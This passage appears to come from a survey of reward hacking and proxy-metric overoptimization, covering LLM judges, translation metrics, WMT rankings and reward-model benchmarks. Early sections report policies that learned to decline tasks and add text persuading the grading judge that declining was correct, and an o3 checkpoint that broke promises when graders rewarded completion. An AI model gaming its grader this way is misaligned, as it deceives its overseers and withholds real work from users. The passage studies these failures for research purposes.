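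The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges learned first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then to match its scores through reinforcement learning. The team used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

The gold scores of policies trained with non-reasoning judges rose and then collapsed, even though most of these policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising.

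The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict this difference. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) on 738 test examples.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell after an early rise |
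| 8B, reasoning, without imitation stage | 0.860 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed and the one with the lowest succeeded, at least by the gold judge's standard. All five agreement figures would pass the usual check, but the differences between them did not show which judge to train on.

### Outputs that fool the gold judge

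The gold scores of the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to manipulate the judge by declining the task, then adding text designed to persuade the judge that declining was correct. One policy did this in all 100 examples they read. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still worked.

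It also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, ranked just behind OpenAI's o3, which scored 92%. Adding a second strong judge therefore offers little protection if it has the same blind spot as the first.

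Training can also make a policy generally more responsive to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often o3 broke a promise to finish a task. A late training checkpoint did so 87% of the time after learning that graders reward completion, but 9% after learning that they reward honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

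How much the gold judge's failure matters depends on which premise we are testing. The third premise is that agreement on ordinary outputs limits the error after optimization, and any fixed reference can test that. If a proxy agrees with the gold judge at first but later gives high scores to outputs that the gold judge scores low, the agreement has not lasted, even if the gold judge is sometimes wrong. Gao and colleagues gave their proxies favorable conditions, with consistent labels on answers from the same policy, and the proxies still stopped agreeing with the gold judge.

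The fourth premise, that the losses are large enough to matter, does require a gold evaluator that judges quality correctly. A proxy trained on the gold evaluator's labels can inherit its mistakes. Optimization against the proxy then exploits the mistakes they share, and the gold curve understates the loss in quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues' rising curves are an extreme case. The gold evaluator can also overstate the loss, since it too is scoring outputs unlike those it learned from, and part of a decline may be its own error. Even a gold evaluator that reproduced human labels perfectly would miss any gap between those labels and what people want.

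### Checked answers instead of a gold evaluator

Math problems avoid this difficulty because a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on grade-school problems, with judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 held-out problems. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

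| Source of reward | Starting AUC | Solutions the judge accepts, step 0 → 150 | Correct answers, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Correct answers | – | – | 33% → 32% |

The last row is a control in which the policy was rewarded for correct answers. That didn't improve this policy either, so the judge didn't cause the flat result with Qwen2.5-7B. But the control shows that the judges did cause the falls in the other three rows. For the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on a larger test, while no judge produced a detectable gain.

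Even the best judge accepted fluent solutions with simple mistakes. In one, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

In these curves, accuracy stayed flat or fell from early on, with no clear hump, because the judges already accepted many wrong solutions and training made such solutions more common. The policies were small and the task was narrow, so the size of the losses may not carry over to other settings, but errors in a gold model can't explain the losses.

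Training tended to teach the policy to get a smaller share of wrong solutions past judges with a higher starting AUC. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between starting AUC and that share was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). A team could reasonably have used AUC to choose Qwen2.5-7B over the weaker judges, but not to choose between Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B. Those two had starting AUCs only 0.003 apart, but the policy ended with 11% correct answers when trained with Llama-3.2-3B and 2% with OLMo-2-1B.

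## Translation metrics when systems are built to score well on them

Translation metrics can be tested with human raters instead of a gold model. Researchers chose metrics for their correlation with human ratings, developers selected translations or trained systems to score well on those metrics, and people then rated the results.

### How a metric selects a translation

A translation model normally outputs a translation to which it assigns a high probability, without using a metric to choose it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones.

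Developers can instead sample many translations and use a metric to choose among them. The simplest method is quality-estimation reranking, which is best-of-n with a quality-estimation metric. Such a metric compares a translation with its source and needs no reference translation.

Many other metrics do need a reference, and a new text has none. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, solves this by using the samples as references for one another:

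1. Sample n translations of the source text.
2. Score each candidate n times, with a different sample as the reference each time.
3. Average each candidate's n scores and keep the candidate with the highest average.

If u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h with y as the reference, MBR chooses the h with the highest value of

(1/n) · Σ u(h, yⱼ),

where y₁ to yₙ are the samples. The average estimates the score that h would get against a human reference, assuming that the model's samples resemble human translations.

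Suppose a model writes three translations of the German sentence "Der Zug fällt heute aus" ("Today's train is cancelled"). The scores are made up.

| Candidate | A as reference | B as reference | C as reference | MBR average | Quality-estimation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train is cancelled today. | 100 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 84 |
| B: Today's train has been cancelled. | 90 | 100 | 40 | 77 | 82 |
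| C: The train leaves today. | 50 | 40 | 100 | 63 | 87 |

MBR picks A, while reranking picks C, a fluent mistranslation, because the quality-estimation metric happens to overrate it. MBR avoids C because C is unlike the other two candidates.

MBR doesn't provide this protection when many samples share a mistake. If B were "The train departs today", it might score 45 with A as the reference and 90 with C. The averages would then be 65 for A, 78 for B and 80 for C, so MBR would also choose C, a mistranslation.

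With 128 candidates, reranking takes 128 metric scores and MBR takes 128², or 16,384. By the best-of-n formula, reranking shifts the output distribution by at most 3.86 nats. MBR shifts it by at most log 128, or 4.85 nats, because choosing one of 128 samples can't make any output more than 128 times as probable.

### Selecting Gemini's translations with one metric

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether translations selected in these ways are better for human readers. For each source text in 14 language pairs, they sampled 128 translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with 17 metrics. Twelve of the metrics used references, so the team applied them through MBR. These included BLEU, chrF and trained metrics such as BLEURT, COMET22, MetricX and XCOMET. The other five were quality-estimation metrics, including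 MetricX-QE and three versions of CometKiwi. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same model.

The table gives average scores on the test sets. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the rest.

| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
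| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 51.7 |

Selecting translations with any of these four metrics improved scores on MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. A developer who selected with MetricX and checked with XCOMET would have seen a gain of 3.2 points. BLEURT scores fell slightly and chrF scores fell a lot.

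The team then collected human ratings for six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese into English. They drew 400 source texts for each pair. Raters marked the errors in every translation, and the errors added up to a score from 0 (best) to 25. One rater scored all the translations of a given source text, so differences in strictness between raters could not favor one method.

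These raters did not generally rate translations selected by a single metric above those from greedy decoding. In four cases they rated them significantly lower: MetricX for Chinese–English, MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam, IndicCOMET (a version of COMET for Indian languages) for English–Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE (a quality-estimation metric for African languages) for English–Swahili. Other trained metrics had given those translations significantly better scores than the greedy ones. The design allowed for 24 combinations of a single metric and a language pair, so chance alone would produce about one significant difference, in either direction.

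Selection mostly changed the kinds of errors in the translations. In languages with plenty of training data, it generally made translations more fluent, and it reduced errors of style and terminology. But in most language pairs it made translations less accurate.

In one Chinese text, the writer phones to ask whether an online order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation 10 error points for inaccuracy and 1 for fluency. The greedy translation was slightly awkward but accurate, and got 1 error point in total. MetricX, computed with the human reference, still scored the wrong translation as better (0.26 against 0.66, where lower is better), and XCOMET-XXL scored it as very slightly better. CometKiwi23-XXL, COMET22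 and MetricX-QE all scored it as worse than the greedy one.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR with MetricX is prone to this kind of error because the metric compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source. A candidate with fluent but invented content that appears in many samples will therefore get a high average score.

The same example shows how noisy the human scores are. One method chose a translation in which the order was "not ready yet", and the rater marked no errors. Another method's translation had "not yet ready", and the same rater gave it 5 error points for inaccuracy. Such inconsistencies partly average out over the 400 texts per language pair, but only one rater scored each translation.

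### An earlier success with BLEURT

Three years earlier, MBR had worked. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from a model with 375 million parameters and chose among them with several metrics. Professional translators marked the errors. These are the results for English–German, where a lower human error score is better:

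| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

MBR with BLEURT reduced the error score by 18%, a significant difference. For German–English, the reduction from 0.35 to 0.27 was not significant. BLEURT, a trained metric that people had adopted for its agreement with raters, therefore passed the test that MetricX and XCOMET later failed. MBR's translations scored 9 BLEU points lower than those from beam search, so a developer who used BLEU as a check would have rejected a real improvement.

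Kovacs and colleagues propose that base systems have since improved so much that selection can improve their translations only a little. They suggest that the earlier gains came from better fluency and style, and that because modern language models are already fluent, metrics now add little except their own errors. They point out that Gemini's greedy translations had few fluency errors and got better scores than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs.

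The error counts from 2021 only partly fit this explanation. In English–German, MBR with BLEURT cut major errors of inappropriate terminology from 151 to 98 and of awkward style from 66 to 46. These two categories account for about three quarters of the reduction in the categories that Freitag and colleagues list. But mistranslations also fell, from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7. Selection therefore made translations more accurate in 2021, but usually made them less accurate in 2024. A lack of fluency errors to fix can explain why the gains vanished, but not why accuracy got worse.

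Selection can also fail when the base system is weak. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a 93-million-parameter model. MBR raised its BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered its human rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. They conclude that MBR needs good samples, since the samples serve as both candidates and references.

The two studies also differ in their metrics, number of samples, languages and raters. Kovacs and colleagues did not have people rate the translations that BLEURT selected. They estimated from the scores of already rated translations that BLEURT would probably not have done much better, but those translations were a biased sample. A proper test would apply one metric to a weak and a strong system and have the same people rate the translations from both.

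### Why a different metric is not an independent check

Developers know that a metric will overrate the translations it was used to select, so they often evaluate with a different metric. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes.

Suppose a metric's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with related metrics, and an error of its own. The three parts are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. If selecting for high scores on this metric raises its average score by 3 points, each part contributes 1 point. A related metric includes the shared error, so its score rises by 2 points, twice the real improvement. The score of a metric from an unrelated family, with different errors of the same size, rises by 1 point, which equals the real improvement.

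Before selection, all three metrics have a correlation of 0.58 with true quality, so a developer can't use correlation with human ratings to decide which of the other two would be a fair check. They would need to know how the metrics' errors correlate with each other, which standard meta-evaluation doesn't report.

Freitag and colleagues' quality-estimation experiment illustrates how related metrics can confirm each other. They reranked the 1,000 English–German samples with the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, the best quality-estimation metrics in the two most recent WMT contests at the time.

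| Selection method | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Both versions scored both sets of reranked translations above beam search, but raters scored both sets below it. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Selecting from the same pool of samples using MBR with BLEURT gave a rating of 4.67, so good candidates were available. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR did better because it penalizes candidates unlike the rest.

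Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for the general problem of using the same or related metrics both to build a system and to evaluate it. They compared two changes to the translation model Tower-v2. The first was a real improvement, replacing the 7-billion-parameter version with the 70-billion one. The second kept the smaller version and used MBR with COMET to choose among 20 of its samples.

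After the real improvement, COMET and chrF agreed on whether an English–Chinese translation had become better or worse in more than 70% of cases. After MBR decoding, they agreed in about 63%, and many of the other translations scored higher on COMET but lower on chrF. Translations whose chrF scores didn't change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Under a published conversion, a gain that large would normally mean people prefer the new system about 95% of the time, but the conversion assumes nobody has optimized for COMET.

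MBR with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same direction, but less strongly. The two metrics have a correlation of 0.75 on individual translations, probably because their developers used similar training data and architectures. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET scores with human scores from WMT's 2024 contest. For a given difference in human score, COMET scored a system too high if that system used COMET for MBR.

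LLM judges behaved like the trained metrics. The team ran MBR for Chinese–English translation with two judge models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Selection method | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
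| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge's selections also improved the other judge's scores, while COMET and chrF scores fell. A team that used one judge to select and the other to evaluate would have reported progress. No human rated these translations, so the judges may have been right and the metrics wrong.

Interference was milder when the team used metrics to choose training data. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translation examples, selected from 10 million either at random or with a quality-estimation metric. Nearly all metrics, including BLEU and chrF, gave higher scores to the models trained on metric-selected data, so the gain is probably real. But the evaluation couldn't show which selection metric was best, because each metric tended to give its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that metric or a closely related one.

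In the 2024 contest, other trained metrics were no better than COMET at judging a system that had optimized COMET. That system, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET, came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. Pombal and colleagues measured each metric's soft pairwise accuracy on every pair of systems that included it. This accuracy is high when the metric's scores and human ratings give similar confidence that one system beats the other. COMET scored 0.828, and MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET scored 0.820 to 0.822. When the other system in the pair was also among the best, COMET scored 0.678 and the other three metrics about 0.65.

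chrF is much less closely related to COMET, but it scored only 0.596, and 0.456 among the best systems. Developers therefore have a poor choice of checks. The accurate metrics share errors with the one they optimized, and the metrics with different errors are inaccurate.

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. They trained a model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that had not been selected with COMET, and then used the predictions in place of the real COMET scores. Overall accuracy was 0.828, the same as COMET's. Among the best systems it was 0.685, which is 0.007 higher than COMET's. This gain is weak evidence that the correction works, because only one system was affected by the inflation.

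### Combining metrics to select translations

If metrics make different mistakes, combining them should make selection safer. In the example with three equal parts, a single metric has a correlation of 0.58 with quality. Averaging two related metrics raises the correlation to 0.63, and averaging two unrelated ones raises it to 0.71. Averaging related metrics never raises it above 0.71, however many are used, because the shared error remains.

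Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The most successful version used all the metrics whose licenses allow commercial use, including MetricX, BLEURT, BLEU and chrF. Human raters rated its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding overall (p < 0.001), and it had the best score of any method in every language pair except English–Hindi.

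In the online-order example, this ensemble avoided the "in stock" translation. Kovacs and colleagues explain that some metrics scored that translation high and others scored it low, so a different candidate had a better average rank.

This is the clearest evidence in translation that better selection can bring gains that people notice, even from a strong base system, but it comes from one model and one set of raters. The full ensemble also takes a lot of computation, since every reference-based metric must score 16,384 combinations. The team's lighter versions first use quality-estimation metrics to keep the best 32 candidates and then apply MBR to those, which reduces the number of scores to 1,024 per reference-based metric.

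An ensemble of metrics is less useful for evaluating a system whose developer optimized it for metrics related to those in the ensemble, as happened in WMT's main translation contest.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

Too many systems entered the 2025 contest for people to rate them all, so the organizers first ranked them automatically. Their ranking, called AutoRank, combined five evaluators for most language pairs: MetricX, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL, and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They put the evaluators' scores on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the averages to run from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst.

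*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that some entrants had optimized for the metrics used in the ranking. The organizers hoped that combining several kinds of evaluator would limit the resulting bias, but noted that trained metrics correlate highly with one another and that entrants might have optimized for LLM judges too.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human ranking, which covers 16 language pairs. For most pairs, raters marked errors in the translations and then scored them from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, did best on AutoRank, coming first in all of these pairs except English–Bhojpuri. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall with human raters.

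| Language pair | AutoRank: Shy-hunyuan-MT | AutoRank: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
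| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues think the difference may come from how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its developers used reinforcement learning, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. Neither was part of AutoRank, which used a smaller version of XCOMET and two other judge models with the same kind of grading prompt. The organizers therefore evaluated the system with different metrics from those used in training, but the two sets were too closely related for this to correct its rank.

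Shy-hunyuan-MT still translated well. Raters placed it among the top five entries, including the human translation, in 11 of the 16 language pairs. It was the best system with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters in 10 pairs. Optimizing for metrics inflated its metric rank without ruining its translations, and may well have improved them. Nobody rated the model before this training, so the size of any gain is unknown.

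Command A allows a rough before-and-after comparison because the organizers entered the standard model and its developers entered CommandA-WMT, a version they had adapted with preference training, reasoning and MBR.

| Language pair | AutoRank, standard → adapted | Human score, standard → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
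| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in every row. Human scores clearly improved in the first three, did not clearly change for Italian, and fell in the last two. The comparison can't isolate the effect of MBR, because the developers changed several things at once and the organizers used a generic prompt for the standard model. It does show that similar AutoRank gains can accompany a clear improvement, no clear change or a large drop in human scores.

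The Egyptian Arabic scores have a partly separate cause. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and raters gave some of them scores close to zero. Kocmi and colleagues point out that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this error, since most of them receive no information about the target language. Systems that were not optimized for metrics also made this error.

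The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt did name the target language, performed better. Its top five systems in Egyptian Arabic were also the human raters' top five. But it badly underestimated the gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1's own translations, scoring them 75 and 84, while human raters scored them 3 and 77.

In other languages, the GPT-4.1 judge was less affected by Shy-hunyuan-MT's training. For translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian, MetricX and XCOMET-XL always scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the GPT-4.1 judge always scored Gemini higher. Human raters gave Gemini the higher average in all of these languages except Korean, where the two systems were statistically tied. Averaging the evaluators' scores hid this disagreement. One pair of systems is not enough to show that LLM judges are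 safer in general, but consistent disagreement between metrics and LLM judges is a good reason to collect human ratings.

### References and evaluators at WMT26

Reference translations may add another source of shared error in the 2026 contest for translation evaluators. According to WMT, any references it provides are machine translations that have been edited by people, automatically selected and reviewed, or both. A metric that compares outputs with these references could inherit the biases of the selection process.

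An entry in that contest shows why human ratings are still necessary. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator and the ranking it produced before its developers had any human scores. Machine translations that people had edited ranked 1.3 on average, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked 13.3. The edited translations may be better, or the evaluator may favor text that began as machine output. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

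## Whether reward model benchmarks predict the trained model

To compare reward models properly, a developer has to train a policy with each one and test the policies. That takes a full training run per reward model, so most developers compare benchmark scores instead. This works only if reward models with higher scores also produce better policies, and several teams have trained enough policies to check.

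### Chosen and rejected answers

Each item in a typical reward model benchmark has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The benchmark score is the share of items in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

The benchmark score is pairwise accuracy, so without ties a score of 80% is equivalent to a Kendall correlation of 0.60. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompt averages can't inflate the score as they inflate a global correlation. Otherwise a benchmark has the same limits as a correlation. It tests a fixed set of outputs, mostly from models other than the one the developer will train, and it ignores the size of score differences, so a chosen answer that scores 0.01 points higher than the rejected one counts as much as one that scores 5 points higher.

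Some newer benchmarks make the reward model find the best answer in a longer list. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) uses both pairs and lists, built from 14 models' answers to real users' prompts. GPT-4o picked the more helpful answer in 81.5% of pairs but found the best answer in only 63.9% of lists. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with it on about 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

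*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six domains, including math, safety and factual accuracy. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. One domain also considers the size of score differences. It asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks that the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

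### Ten reward models with noisy labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold evaluator with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold.

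The team optimized a policy against each reward model in two ways: best-of-1,280, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They wanted to predict policy regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the gold evaluator at the same KL divergence. Nobody can compute that best policy, so they used a ratio instead:

(gold score after optimizing the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold evaluator − starting gold score)

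Suppose optimizing the gold evaluator raises the gold score from 1 to 3, and optimizing a proxy raises it from 1 to 2.5. The ratio of the proxy's gain to the gold evaluator's gain is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. A higher ratio means less regret, so a useful benchmark's scores should correlate positively with it.

| Agreement between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.75 | 0.61 |
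| Pearson's r | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how highly the policy from the most accurate proxy ranked among the nine, calculated as 1 divided by its rank and averaged over the gold evaluators. Choosing a proxy at random would give 0.31, and always getting the second-best policy would give 0.50. Choosing by accuracy therefore worked much better than choosing at random, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

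The conditions favored the benchmark, because random label flips add noise but no shared bias, and the prompts used to measure accuracy were also used to test the policies. As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the benchmark's prompts with rewritten ones, the correlation for PPO kept falling. In another test, the correlation for best-of-n was much lower among reward models that differed in the amount of training data than among those that differed in their base model. The team suggests this was because the models trained on different amounts of data had such similar accuracies, which is another case of restriction of range.

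Using the policy's own answers in the benchmark did not consistently improve prediction. When they replaced the original answers from many models, Spearman's ρ fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the answers mattered more. PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs of a very good and a middling answer, and best-of-n results from pairs of a middling and a poor one. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring answers, so agreement about good answers matters more.

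Using five answers per prompt instead of two also helped slightly. For PPO, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the results for PPO varied more than that between two experiments with the same reward models and no KL penalty. The Spearman correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment but 0.48 in a separate comparison of KL penalties.

### Expected overoptimization at a given accuracy

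Wen and colleagues also worked out how much overoptimization to expect at each level of accuracy. They assume that the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves with variances σ_r² for quality and σ² for noise. As in the jointly normal model, a fixed share of any gain in proxy score is then real:

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

They call d the degree of overoptimization, although a higher d means that more of the gain is real.

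Accuracy depends on the same two variances. The proxy misorders two answers when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in quality, and this happens with probability arctan(σ/σ_r)/π. The team wrote this probability as an integral and solved it numerically, but with the arctangent form we can eliminate the variances:

d = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
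|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

In the best-of-n results, some pairs of proxy and gold lay well off the curve this model predicts, so a benchmark score may not be all a developer needs. The gold score hardly fell as n increased when the reward model with clean labels served as gold. It visibly declined for nearly all the proxies when the gold was the reward model with 15% of its labels flipped, even though some of these proxies had similar accuracy to those in the first case.

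Under the model's assumptions the gold score can't decline, so these results are more than random scatter around the curve. Wen and colleagues attribute them to variants of Goodhart's law other than the regressional one. A proxy that loses half of its gain to noise can have the same accuracy as one that eventually makes the policy worse.

### A correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16

The best evidence for static benchmarks comes from Malik and colleagues. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, then had 113 reward models choose among the answers. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test result of the answers it chose. The benchmark's factuality domain was the most predictive, and its math domain predicted math and coding results especially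 well.

The 0.87 comes from real test results for many reward models, so it is strong evidence that a benchmark can help a team choose a reward model for best-of-16. But best-of-16 is mild optimization, and the test covers only one, fairly weak policy. Stronger models were also tried, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the reward models had little to choose between. Teams that use a strong policy therefore can't assume that the benchmark will predict small differences in their results.

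The 113 reward models also ranged widely in quality, which raises a correlation. The paper lists individual results for 17 reward models that the team also used in training. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.92, but it drops to 0.66 without the three that had been deliberately trained on flipped preferences. A correlation of 0.66 is still useful, and the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the three best at choosing answers.

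### The same reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of the 17 reward models, using PPO with a KL penalty. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tests, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
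| 9 from the policy's own lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 3 trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

PPO results hardly varied among the nine reward models from the policy's own lineage, although their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. The benchmark could identify terrible reward models but not the best of the decent ones.

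The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model but were trained differently after that. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that developers should copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. But the lineage finding rests on three reward models with the same base, and the experiment doesn't explain why they improved the policy so little.

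The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped preferences. Developers would never consider those three, so the negative correlation is closer to what they would face, at least if their candidates included reward models from another lineage. RewardBench and three other sets of benchmark scores showed the same pattern.

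The team reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so the results don't show whether performance later fell. The differences between the nine similar reward models might have been larger if training had continued past the best checkpoint.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain one way an accurate reward model can still train a policy badly. The further an answer's reward is above the policy's average, the more reinforcement learning raises that answer's probability. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy tends to write, the policy changes very slowly. Reward variance measures how much the scores vary across the policy's own answers to one prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the reward model orders the answers.

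Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with probability 1/3 each and almost never writes D.

| Answer | True quality | Accurate model's score | Flawed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
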